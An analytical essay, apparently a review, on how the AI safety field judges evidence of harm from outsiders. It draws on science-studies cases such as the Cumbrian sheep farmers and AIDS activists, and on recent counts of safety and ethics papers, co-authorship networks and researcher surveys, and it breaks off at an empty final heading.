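# How the AI safety field evaluates evidence of harm from other disciplines and from independent researchers

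## The field, the outsiders and the study of credibility

AI safety is a field of research and policy work whose members say they aim to stop artificial intelligence from harming people. Much of the evidence that AI systems do harm comes from outside the field. Criminologists, librarians, social scientists and independent researchers have all brought it harm claims, which are statements, offered with evidence, that an AI system has hurt people or will. Many of these people are outsiders, meaning that they have no training, job or publication record in AI safety or in machine learning, the branch of computing in which systems learn from data.

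Other sciences have dealt with outsiders for longer, and have erred both by dismissing them and by trusting them too readily. *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, by the sociologist Wynne, describes how British scientists ignored hill farmers who correctly warned, after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, that an experiment on contaminated sheep would fail. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) describes a televised plane crash in 1984 that newspapers took as proof that a new safety fuel was useless, a conclusion that specialists rejected. Sociologists have developed concepts for sorting such cases, but applying them to AI safety takes some care, partly because the field's boundaries are unclear.

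### What counts as AI safety

The field centres on people concerned with alignment (getting advanced AI systems to act in line with human interests), deliberate misuse and catastrophe. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) lists activities that include theoretical work on alignment, testing how well models withstand hostile inputs, trying to read a model's internal computations, evaluating dangerous capabilities and, increasingly, proposing ways to govern AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, influenced the field's early development. Many people in the field discuss their work on a website called the AI Alignment Forum. Some work in universities or at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A neighbouring community, AI ethics, studies discrimination, loss of privacy, lack of accountability and other documented social harms.

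The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They call this the Safety Conception. Many people in the field would agree. In an influential 2016 research agenda, Dario Amodei and colleagues wrote of unintended and harmful behaviour in badly designed systems, and official bodies have since used similar language. Under the Safety Conception, a study of racial bias in hiring software is AI safety research just as much as a study of how an AI might help a bioterrorist.

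The two philosophers then borrow a distinction between a *manifest* concept, which people believe they are applying, and an *operative* concept, which determines the cases they actually include. The manifest concept of AI safety is preventing harm, but they argue that the operative one is often narrower. Some definitions confine the field wholly or mainly to catastrophes from future systems. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues emphasised "long-term and long-tail risks", and the Alignment Forum's founders justify the site by the danger that misaligned AI poses to civilisation. Other authors treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems and estimates how likely they are. Making this a condition of membership would exclude anyone who doesn't use engineering methods, as well as some of the field's own canon, such as Nick Bostrom's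 theoretical arguments about superintelligent machines.

The evidence for this gap consists mostly of definitions and mission statements, and some of it depends on interpretation. For example, Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote a well-known introduction to "AGI safety" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with the full range of human abilities). Harding and Kirk-Giannini read the phrase as another name for the whole field, but it could as easily mean one specialism. Such texts show what people prioritize, but they reveal little about whether those people would reject a sound study of biased hiring software. Publication counts do show that AI safety and AI ethics researchers work largely separately.

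Another fair reply is that fields may specialise. A heart surgeon who declines to set a broken leg is not denying that the leg is broken. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with, which projects get priority and which experts policymakers consult. If a government asks AI safety experts about harm from AI and hears only about catastrophe, other harms get left out of the discussion. They therefore want people who study social harms and people who study catastrophic ones to work more closely together, and both to take part when politicians discuss AI safety. The argument is convincing where the field claims to cover AI harm in general. They extend it to any attempt at a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its label, which is harder to accept because a group that announces a narrow subject and keeps to it does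 not mislead anyone.

Even the broad conception leaves out some research. Work on whether people who hold power through AI do so legitimately, or on justice for people an algorithm has already wronged, may have little to do with reducing harm. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe it, safety research also largely assumes that a given outcome is harmful and that, with enough information, someone could measure whether it has happened. An outsider who disputes the measurement itself may therefore fall outside the field even when it is defined broadly.

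The vagueness of "safety" can still be useful. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls AI safety a boundary object, a term for something that lets different communities cooperate on a loose common understanding while each keeps its own definition. Wang compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, in which safety covers discrimination and independent audits, with SB 1047, a 2024 Californian bill about mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. A single presidential order could nonetheless put civil rights, labour disruption and biosecurity under the heading of safety, and so draw on people who disagree about what the word means. But the vagueness disadvantages people who take the word at face value. Wang cites Virginia Eubanks and others who had long warned that automated social services deepen discrimination,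 and notes that such systems harm marginalised groups in normal operation. Wang leaves open whether that makes the systems "misaligned".

### Boundary-work

Sociologists call the drawing of such lines boundary-work. Philosophers and sociologists had long tried to say what separates science from everything else. Karl Popper's test, for instance, was whether data could in principle refute a theory. When Gieryn (1983) wrote *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, recent studies suggested that none of these attempts had succeeded. Yet editors, funders and universities draw the line every day, so Gieryn proposed studying how people do it in practice. He found that members of a field attribute chosen characteristics to science in order to set up a social boundary that marks some other activity as non-science.

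Scientists sometimes change how they describe science when they expand into territory that others hold. John Tyndall, a Victorian scientist who campaigned for public support of research, had two rivals, the Church and the engineers. Against the Church, he described science as empirical and useful. Engineers could already show their usefulness with steam engines and telegraphs, so against them he described science as theoretical and worth pursuing without any application, like the study of Homer.

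Scientists also use boundaries to expel rivals. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, George Combe promoted phrenology, the reading of character from bumps on the skull, as a science that anyone could check by observation. The city's anatomists replied that only people with the right training could judge it. Combe failed to get the university's chair of logic, the School of Arts refused to let phrenologists use its lecture halls, and the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely took up their questions. A field can accept part of an outsider's claim and still exclude the outsider, as when physiological psychologists later adopted some phrenological ideas without admitting Combe to their field.

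The remaining use is to protect a field's autonomy. In 1982 some officials in the Reagan administration wanted to restrict scientific publication because they believed the Soviet military was benefiting from American research. A National Academy of Sciences panel responded by distinguishing basic university research from the technology others develop from it, and attributed nearly all the leaks to the technology. When the panel discussed funding, it separated the two less sharply and described basic research as the foundation of American technological leadership. An AI company makes a similar distinction when it blames a harm on the customer who deployed its model.

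None of this shows that a boundary is in the wrong place. Gieryn expressly refused to accuse these people of bad faith. Science really is both theoretical and empirical, so Tyndall could choose which side to emphasize without lying. The Edinburgh case is a clearer example, because the anatomists had reputations and posts to protect and phrenology was also false. William Hamilton, a philosopher, tested Combe's claim that the cerebellum controls sexual activity and is larger in men than in women, and found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, so exact measurements did not matter. A group's interest in keeping someone out is a good reason to re-examine the evidence, but it does not show that the group is wrong. Critics also cannot appeal to a universal rule that the group has broken. Gieryn examined later disputes, including cold fusion, in *Cultural Boundaries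 of Science* and found no stable criteria that absolutely separate science from the rest.

### Expertise with and without credentials

Even if there is no universal rule, a field has to decide whom to listen to. Collins and Evans divide this difficulty into two problems. The Problem of Legitimacy arises when certified experts settle technical questions of public concern among themselves and exclude people with relevant knowledge. Sociologists responded by arguing for wider participation, which raised the Problem of Extension, or how to justify limiting who participates. Collins and Evans thought exclusion was still the more pressing problem in practical politics, but they wanted a principled limit on participation because governments have to choose their experts before scientists reach a consensus.

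They set the limit by expertise, which they treat as something real that people acquire through experience, not just a label that others give them. They distinguish two kinds, based on their own fieldwork. A sociologist who enters a laboratory with no expertise in its science may, after long exposure, reach *interactional expertise*, the ability to discuss a field competently with its practitioners without being able to do its work. *Contributory expertise* is the ability to do the work and add to it. Neither requires a certificate, and degrees don't show who has contributory expertise on a disputed question, because the dozen or so scientists who have done experiments or theory on it hold the same degrees as thousands of colleagues who have not.

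Some people without degrees therefore count as experts, while most scientists count as members of the general public on most questions, because their beliefs about distant fields come from simplified accounts. A machine learning researcher has no special standing on how police forces record crime, nor a criminologist on how a neural network learns, unless they have learned about the subject.

Collins and Evans used two public crash tests to show that their theory sometimes recommends less participation. In July 1984 Britain's electricity board crashed a train at high speed into a flask for spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman told television viewers that if this did not convince them, nothing would. In December NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration crashed a remotely controlled Boeing 720 loaded with anti-misting kerosene, a fuel designed to make fires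 after a crash less likely. Fire almost completely destroyed the aircraft, and viewers and newspapers concluded that the fuel had failed. Other experts disputed both conclusions. The flask's wagon had no wheels to dig into the ground and perhaps worsen the impact, and there were no rails beyond the point of collision to pierce the flask. The aircraft had come down harder than intended, a steel pylon had entered one engine, and much of the fuel remained unburned and at first cooled the flames. Collins and Evans would have left such judgements to specialists, provided that these included the environmental and safety groups' own specialists.

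Collins and Evans admit that their theory has a gap. It separates experts from non-experts within a field but gives almost no guidance on which fields are relevant. Astrologers, for example, have mastered a difficult skill, but Collins and Evans exclude them because astrology is not continuous with the knowledge of scientists working on the question. They call their own remarks on this "groping". Disputes in AI safety are often about which fields are relevant. People who doubt a criminologist's evidence usually accept the criminologist's expertise but doubt that criminology bears on what the next language model will do.

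### The sheep farmers' warning

Wynne's study of Cumbria, in the north of England, is the usual test of these ideas. In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl cloud onto the British uplands. Scientists and politicians dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas. Scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks, but at the end of that period the government made it indefinite. The ban initially covered about five hundred farms in Cumbria. Within three months this had fallen to a hundred and fifty, which were still restricted when Wynne wrote.

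The scientists had relied on a model based on alkaline clay soils, where caesium binds chemically and stays out of plants. The Cumbrian fells have acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so plant roots take it up and the sheep eat it again. The mistake took about two years to become apparent.

The farmers' own knowledge was of sheep and hill farming. To test whether bentonite, a mineral, would bind the caesium, researchers spread it at several concentrations on fenced plots and compared the sheep from each. The farmers pointed out that sheep used to roaming the open fell would lose condition behind a fence, ruining the experiment. The researchers went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the work for the reasons the farmers had given. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, but hill farms have very little of it, and one farmer said the valley would be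 "reduced to a desert in days".

Collins and Evans object to calling this lay expertise. The farmers were specialists without certificates, a small group with knowledge as esoteric as any scientist's. They had contributory expertise but lacked interactional expertise, so they could not press their point in terms the ministry would accept. Only one side needs interactional expertise, so the scientists could have combined the two bodies of knowledge themselves if they had learned enough hill farming to follow what the farmers were telling them. The farmers' expertise also did not depend on their having a stake. Collins and Evans imagine that London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would then have had the owners' right to a political say, but the farmers would still have had the expertise.

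Many of the farmers also suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, the nearby nuclear complex, where a reactor fire in 1957 had led to years of official secrecy. Scientists replied that the ratio of two caesium isotopes ruled out the plant as the source, since it was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in older material from Sellafield. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium was from Chernobyl and attributed the rest to other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers had therefore been right to distrust the scientists' certainty, but they were not right about everything. Some accused the authorities of having known all along that the contamination would last, while others accused them of arrogant ignorance, and the two charges cannot both be literally true. The farmers knew from experience how fencing affects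 sheep, and living beside Sellafield had given them reason for suspicion, but neither had equipped them to work out where the caesium came from.

Wynne explains the farmers' reaction as specialists defending their social identity after outside experts had treated them as if they knew nothing. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field* questions whether that interpretation adds much. The answer matters little for judging harm claims, because the fences would have spoiled the experiment regardless of how anyone felt about identity.

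### How AIDS activists won a hearing

American AIDS activists also began without credentials, and they got much further. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) examines how they did it. The activists objected to the design of clinical trials. To get clean data, researchers excluded patients who had already taken certain drugs, and sometimes threatened to expel those who took other medicines without permission. Terry Sutton, who feared going blind from an infection, could not enter a trial of a drug that might have saved his sight because he had already tried a different one. Activists argued that such rules defeated their own purpose, because desperate patients lied to get into trials or cheated once they were in.

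The activists first learned the scientific vocabulary. Mark Harrington, a scriptwriter with no scientific training, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for the protest group ACT UP. A virologist recalled that he would have punished a medical student for a talk as inaccurate as Harrington's first one to researchers, but said Harrington had since become a sophisticated contributor. The activists also established themselves as the organised voice of patients. They combined moral and methodological arguments, saying that a trial open to women, minorities and drug users would be fairer and that its results would hold for more of the people who would eventually take the drug. Finally, they took sides in an existing dispute among researchers over whether trials should be "fastidious", with uniform subjects, or "pragmatic", resembling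 ordinary medical practice. Activists eventually gained full voting seats on the National Institutes of Health (NIH) committees that supervise the development of AIDS drugs. They also won support for trials that had broader entry criteria and let patients take other medicines.

In Collins and Evans's terms, interactional expertise allowed the activists to bring their experience as patients into the discussion. Their success also had other causes. More than a thousand people demonstrated at the Food and Drug Administration in 1988, and again at the NIH in 1990, which helped make officials pay attention. Researchers also needed patients to enrol in trials and follow the rules. A librarian who has collected references invented by a chatbot has no such leverage over the company that built it. The leading activists were also mostly white, middle-class and well educated, and Epstein thinks these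 advantages helped them turn what they learned into credibility.

In the process, several leading activists came to support something like the fastidious trials they had once attacked, and colleagues accused them of losing touch with the patients they spoke for. Epstein found little or no evidence that the establishment had co-opted them in any fundamental sense. They wanted hard data because hope of a quick cure had faded and the benefits of existing drugs were in dispute. Their change of position looks at least partly like learning. Still, a field that listens only to outsiders who have mastered its language may hear mainly from those who have come to share its outlook, and it is difficult to tell from a distance whether they were persuaded or absorbed into the field.

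### Measurement and error

Some disputes between outsiders and a field are about what a number means. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures what people say it measures. The British train crash tested whether one flask, on a wagon without wheels, survived one collision. The chairman presented it as a test of whether the whole method of transport was safe. Even if every instrument had worked perfectly, the result would not have supported that conclusion. Outsiders are often well placed to notice such a gap because they know the thing that the number is supposed to represent. Part of the dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, was about construct validity.

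A field makes a *false rejection* when it rejects a true claim of harm, and a *false acceptance* when it accepts a false one. A field's *credibility filters* are the rules and habits it uses to decide which claims to examine, publish or act on, such as a demand for a doctorate or an editor's impatience with unfamiliar vocabulary. A stricter filter lets through fewer false claims but usually stops more true ones, unless it is also better at distinguishing them. Rejecting a true claim because the subject is someone else's responsibility is also a false rejection, though a less serious one if someone else is dealing with it.

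A field is more likely to notice that it accepted a wrong claim than that it rejected a correct one, because people who act on a wrong claim tend to find out, while a claim that nobody examines may never be confirmed. The Cumbrian farmers could show that they had been right about the fences only because the researchers built them. A field's memory is therefore a poor guide to how well its filters work, and an account of the motives behind them is not much better. To show that a boundary is badly placed, someone has to go back to the claims the field rejected, find out how many were true and how much harm they concerned, and compare that with the wrong claims the same boundary kept out. Any rule for judging experts needs this kind of comparison to support it.

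## Counts of the harms and evidence in AI safety papers

Several teams have counted what AI safety researchers publish, whom they write with and how often they refer to AI ethics. These counts miss most rejected claims, which seldom leave a public record. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) uses the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three natural language processing (computing with human language) and three ethics and society. The ethics conferences are small and supplied only 2.5% of the papers. *Whose Safety?* examines what happened to research on harm to Black people as AI safety grew, but its data also show more generally which harms and kinds of evidence appear in AI safety papers.

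### How language models sorted the papers

Language models sorted the papers in two stages. In the first, a cheap model from the DeepSeek family put each paper into one of four classes: AI ethics, AI safety, the reliability and explanation of narrower systems, or general machine learning. Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on the harms that AI systems cause to people and groups. They defined safety as work to align or protect very capable systems, or to understand how they operate, in order to prevent misuse, catastrophe and loss of control. This is close to the narrow operative definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe. Silva and Oduro chose it because AI companies use it in the frameworks that determine when they must act on a risk. They told the model to choose ethics or safety when in doubt, since a second reading could remove a wrongly included paper but could not recover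 a lost one. The first stage kept 8,374 papers.

In the second stage, another DeepSeek model reread those abstracts, following much longer instructions. It dropped any paper in which safety or ethics was only a minor topic, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. For each remaining paper, it recorded the methods, the kinds of evidence, whether the abstract mentioned harm to people or social groups, and how the abstract treated race.

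Silva and Oduro then repeated both stages on samples with Gemma 4, a model from a different family. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper in 98% of cases. They agreed on whether an abstract mentioned social harm 85% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. They also agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was more than a side note, but kappa was only 0.46 because most papers passed, which made chance agreement likely. One of the two researchers judged all 131 labels on which the models differed and sided with the main model on 96.

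These checks are better than none, but they cannot catch a paper that both models misread in the same way. Silva and Oduro also give agreement figures only for the labels on harm, race and subject matter, not for those on methods and evidence, which some of their most striking results depend on.

### Evidence from models and evidence from people

The table gives the main contrasts. A paper can use several methods, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

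| Share of papers with | AI safety (2,182 papers) | AI ethics (4,226 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Human studies | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Any mention of harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |

About 24 safety papers in six years included a study of people, and about nine audited a system. Ethics papers include human studies more often, but roughly nine in ten have none. The 1.1% figure understates how many safety researchers involve people in some way, because the coding scheme has a separate label for people who rate a model's outputs, and the comparison leaves that label out.

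Under the coding rules, an abstract that mentions only "harmful content" in general, or only catastrophic risk, does not count as mentioning harm to people or social groups. The 11.3% could therefore exclude a paper that warned of an engineered pandemic killing millions. Only 37% of safety abstracts describe no harm of any kind. Most of the others describe what a model does wrong, such as producing harmful outputs or giving in to a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round its restrictions), without saying who is harmed.

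How often safety papers mention social harm also depends heavily on their subject. Three specialisms make up 72% of the safety papers: interpretability (trying to read a model's internal computations), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training. Only 2% of interpretability papers mention social harm, compared with 17% of alignment training papers and 22% of red-teaming papers. A researcher studying how a model represents grammar, for example, has little reason to mention who might be harmed. Still, the share of all safety papers mentioning social harm hardly changed as the field grew, from 10.6% in 2020–22 to 11.3% in 2023–25. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook the number of ethics papers (1,213).

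The figures in the ethics column are high partly because Silva and Oduro define ethics research by its concern with harm to people. They also classify work on social bias in language models as ethics unless the researchers treat it mainly as a safety problem in the most advanced systems. They concede that their finding that race research counts as ethics is "partly true by construction", and they do not rest their argument on it. The contrast between 11.3% and 77.8% has the same weakness, though less so.

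The counts change a good deal under a broader definition of safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), treats any effort to reduce harm from AI as safety, so it includes tests of privacy and ethics. If the two columns of the table are pooled to approximate that definition, 55% of the papers mention social harm and about 7% include a human study. The claim that AI safety papers rarely mention harm to people is true of what companies call frontier safety, but not of AI safety as Harding and Kirk-Giannini would define it.

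### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used lists of co-authors to examine whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They started from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences, kept those that contained at least one of 216 safety or ethics keywords, and had a language model discard the irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They labelled each paper by its keywords and each author by their papers, then mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

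Of these collaborations, 83.1% joined two people from the same community. The share was 73.5% among collaborations that included a safety researcher and 68.2% among those that included an ethics researcher. The total is higher than either share because a collaboration between the communities lowers both shares but is counted only once in the total. For each such collaboration, there were 2.77 between safety researchers and 2.14 between ethics researchers, which gives a total of (2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1), or 83.1%. If people in groups of these sizes were paired at random, only about half of collaborations would be within a community.

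This arithmetic works only if every link joins people whom Roytburg and Miller placed on one side or the other, yet they describe 51% of these authors as mixed because their papers contained both safety and ethics keywords. Roytburg and Miller must have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each to a side, but they do not explain which. If they left them out, the 83.1% excludes the people most likely to work across the divide.

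Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the communities depends on a few individuals. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of these chains, and the best-connected 5% lay on 88.1%. As a control, Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same authors, and the top 5% still lay on 86.4% of the chains. Nearly all of the dependence therefore comes from a few people in the whole network having a great many co-authors, and it would exist between almost any two groups drawn from that network.

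The evidence on distance between the communities is also mixed. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Roytburg and Miller report that five co-authorship steps connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% if the labels were assigned at random. But ethics researchers are slightly less connected to one another than to safety researchers, with five steps connecting 15.0% of their pairs. The apparent separation between the communities may therefore partly reflect sparse co-authorship among ethics researchers.

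The studies also define the safety community differently. According to the preprint, Roytburg and Miller told their language model to count work on making advanced AI robust and reliable as safety. Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 papers that this method had classed as safety and found that only 27% fell into their own safety class. For ethics papers, the figure was 81%. The co-authorship results therefore cover a wider group of researchers than the table does.

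### Four ways of dealing with the other community

People can learn from a field without coauthoring papers with its members. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined what AI ethics and AI safety researchers wrote about each other's communities in 3,555 papers, half from each. The ethics papers come from the two main ethics conferences. The safety papers include preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, which matters because safety researchers often publish outside conferences.

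Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which the communities deal with each other:

- *Radical confrontation* is an active effort to discredit the other side.
- *Disengagement* is a refusal to engage with the substance of the disagreement.
- *Compartmentalized coexistence* means acknowledging the other side while pursuing a separate agenda.
- *Critical bridging* means setting out the disagreements openly while looking for problems to work on together.

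A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly the paper engaged with the other field's positions and one for how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Papers that scored low on both scales counted as disengagement, and papers that scored high on both counted as bridging. Papers that scored high only on engagement counted as confrontation, and those that scored high only on combining concerns counted as coexistence.

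Disengagement accounted for 95.4% of the papers, while 72 papers fell under coexistence, 59 under bridging and 32 under confrontation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as deliberate, but they count any paper that doesn't discuss the other field. A researcher who proposes a better way to detect unusual inputs to an image classifier may never have had a reason to mention AI ethics. Some of the papers counted as disengaged did avoid the other field deliberately, but how many is unknown.

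Three-quarters of AI ethics papers never refer to AI safety, while 60% of safety papers never refer to AI ethics. Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 come from ethics and six from safety. Some of the ethics papers argue, for instance, that fears of losing control over AI presume abilities that deployed systems often lack. Unlike Gieryn's anatomists, who disputed phrenology in public, AI safety researchers hardly ever argue in their papers that evidence of social harm is unsound. They may dismiss it elsewhere, perhaps in peer reviews, in hiring or on internet forums, but these counts don't cover those places.

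The small categories are less certain than the large one. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers, the kappa between their scores and the model's was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination. They then read the model's reasons where they disagreed with it and changed some of their own scores, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The later figures are not an independent check, because the model's reasons had influenced their scores.

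### Absence and rejection

None of these studies observed anyone rejecting a harm claim, and counts of accepted papers can't show why a claim is missing. Reviewers may have rejected it, but it is also possible that nobody did the research, that a criminologist did it and published in a criminology journal, or that a paper made the claim in its body but not in its abstract.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes its reviews and decisions, so rejected papers can be studied too. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, analysed 50,289 papers from 2021 to 2026 and found that acceptance rates ranged from 18.3% to 46.0% depending on the topic. Topic helped predict the decision even among papers with the same reviewer score. Papers labelled "Societal/Fairness" were among those that did worst.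 This is suggestive, but the label existed only in 2024, and Xu and colleagues warn that people may have been unsure what it covered. They also stress that equal scores need not mean equal quality, so the reviewers may have had good reasons. The figures also exclude anyone who never thought of submitting to ICLR, such as a librarian.

Silva and Oduro found that only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, were on four of the field's best-known worries: keeping an untrustworthy AI under control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. AI safety researchers clearly do not dismiss these dangers. The count is presumably low in part because they publish such work in preprints, workshops and company reports, which Silva and Oduro excluded. A low count of conference papers on discrimination therefore does not by itself show that the field rejects evidence about discrimination.

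Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included preprints from safety laboratories, but still found that methods involving affected people as participants, and words such as "injustice" and "disparity", were almost entirely absent from the safety papers. A different place of publication does not seem to explain the absence of this kind of work.

The fact that Silva and Oduro read only abstracts is also unlikely to explain the scarcity of human studies. If safety researchers ran such studies as often as ethics researchers, about nine in ten of those who did would have had to leave them out of the abstract, which is hard to believe given how much work they take. The definition of safety does not explain the scarcity either, since researchers can study misuse or loss of control with human participants. The exact percentages are uncertain because agreement figures for methods are missing, but errors would have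 to be very one-sided to account for a tenfold gap. The separation between co-authors is also well supported, at least among people who work mainly on one side. The 11.3% figure is weaker because it depends on what counts as safety and what counts as harm.

### Race and the theory behind the count

Silva and Oduro designed their study to test a theory, and their starkest results concern race. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. To avoid relying on their own class labels, they also examined the papers' wording. Of 254 papers that focus on race, 245 describe the racial harm in the vocabulary of ethics, and only three use the vocabulary of safety, either alone or with that of ethics. More than half of the 254 appeared at the three small ethics conferences.

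The theory comes from the Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter, who argued in 2003 that modern Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he were all of humanity. Silva and Oduro infer that the scope of AI safety determines whose suffering counts as catastrophe and whose as mere bias, and they conclude that this distinction depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. They connect this to work by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace some of the ideas behind AI safety to the eugenics movement.

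Silva and Oduro stated three expectations and said what would have refuted each one. They expected that race-focused research would stay out of the conferences where safety research appears, that safety researchers would rely on measurements of models, and that authors would describe racial harm as bias. All three held, but ordinary specialisation predicts the same results, since computer scientists who like measuring models might leave discrimination to neighbouring fields out of training and habit. Silva and Oduro did not code how severe any harm was, so their data cannot rule out severity as a reason some harms are treated as safety problems and others are not. A sharper test would compare how often safety researchers name Black people with how often they name other groups, such as women or the elderly. Safety abstracts mostly describe the behaviour of models, though, so they probably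 mention hardly anyone. Wynter's readers could answer that talking about humanity without asking who is included is the habit she criticised. That is a serious argument about the idea of safety, but it needs support from history and philosophy because the counts fit either explanation.

Silva and Oduro also suggest that most research on harm to Black communities draws on participants, deployed systems or audits, but their figures don't establish this. Of the 77 papers that name those communities, 21% use participants, 19% use deployed systems and 14% use audits. These shares add up to 54%, so they represent a majority of the papers only if almost no paper uses more than one of the three.

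Specialisation is a weaker excuse when the field's own tools cause the harm. Silva and Oduro list papers from 2020 to 2025 whose authors found that filters for toxic language, and in one case alignment training, disadvantaged racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The papers' authors all framed this work as ethics, but it bears directly on whether a safety measure is safe. The people who build the filters are best placed to use the findings, though a count of papers cannot show whether they have read them.

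## Surveys, interviews and fieldwork among AI safety researchers

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked experts on AI safety and ethics why AI safety researchers so rarely study people, which counts of papers cannot explain. They surveyed 93 experts, and interviewed 17 of them, about human-subject research, which collects data directly from people by experiment, survey, interview or fieldwork.

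They recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which attracts both communities. They invited attendees with some record of research, such as a published paper or a senior post, and found others through social media and searches for people who had written influential papers. Of the respondents, 32 described their area as technical (alignment or interpretability, for example), 26 as sociotechnical (psychology, social science, empirical work on fairness), 25 as governance (law, policy, economics) and 10 as normative (philosophy and ethics). About 71% worked or studied at universities, and only seven worked in industry.

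### What researchers do and what they would like to do

Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how often they did each of several kinds of human-subject research, and how far they would incorporate each into their work. Bo and colleagues subtracted the first rating from the second and found a positive gap for every kind of research in every area. They conclude that researchers value human-subject research more than they practise it. Sociotechnical researchers gave higher ratings than technical and governance researchers on both questions, as one would expect, since many of them trained in these methods.

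Subtracting the first score from the second is less reliable than it seems, because the first scale runs from "never" to "always" and the second from "definitely not" to "definitely". Someone who interviews users in half their projects, and would definitely do so wherever it was relevant, gets a positive gap without wanting to change anything. Respondents could also express interest without committing to anything. The survey did not include the same questions about benchmarks or proofs, so respondents may want to do more of everything.

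The interviews give better evidence of why researchers are interested. A technical researcher in industry complained that colleagues make up a 0-to-100 scale with no construct validity, declare it the measure of goodness and expect everyone to align around it. Another technical researcher said that the hard part was defining a bad output, and that their own work assumed somebody had already done so. Bo and colleagues add a precedent from explainable AI, where researchers built tools assuming that people work better with a system that explains itself. Later experiments with people found that explanations could increase over-reliance and lead to worse decisions.

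### How technical researchers compare

Bo and colleagues compared the areas more directly by describing four risks and asking how useful several methods would be against each. Some methods involved people, such as testing employees' programming skills over time, and others, such as running a benchmark, did not. They then modelled how the ratings differed between the two kinds of method.

For a sociotechnical researcher considering a serious and current risk, human methods scored 0.74 points higher. This preference was 0.38 points smaller for less serious risks and 0.33 smaller for future ones. It was also 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers (p = .017, so a difference this large would be unlikely if the two groups really had the same preferences). Governance researchers' preference was 0.24 points smaller, which was not statistically significant. If the effects simply add up, the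 model predicts these preferences, with positive numbers favouring human methods:

| Risk | Sociotechnical | Governance | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions in courts, medicine and hiring (serious, current) | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Human extinction (serious, future) | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Loss of programming skills (less serious, current) | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Loss of linguistic diversity (less serious, future) | 0.03 | −0.21 | −0.29 |

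Technical researchers prefer human methods for studying biased decisions, are close to indifferent on extinction and programming skills, and lean against human methods only on language. Bo and colleagues write that technical researchers "systematically undervalue" human methods compared with sociotechnical researchers. But the survey shows only that the groups disagree, since sociotechnical researchers might overvalue the methods they know best.

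The preferences also depend on which methods the survey offered. For extinction, the methods involving people were apparently exercises with expert red-teamers and interviews with teams that had deployed powerful systems. Nobody can interview the victims of a future catastrophe, so indifference to these methods is weak evidence of how a technical researcher would treat testimony from someone a system has already harmed.

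Technical researchers also reported collaborating less than sociotechnical and governance researchers did, which fits the separation that Roytburg and Miller found among co-authors.

### Time, money and doubts about method

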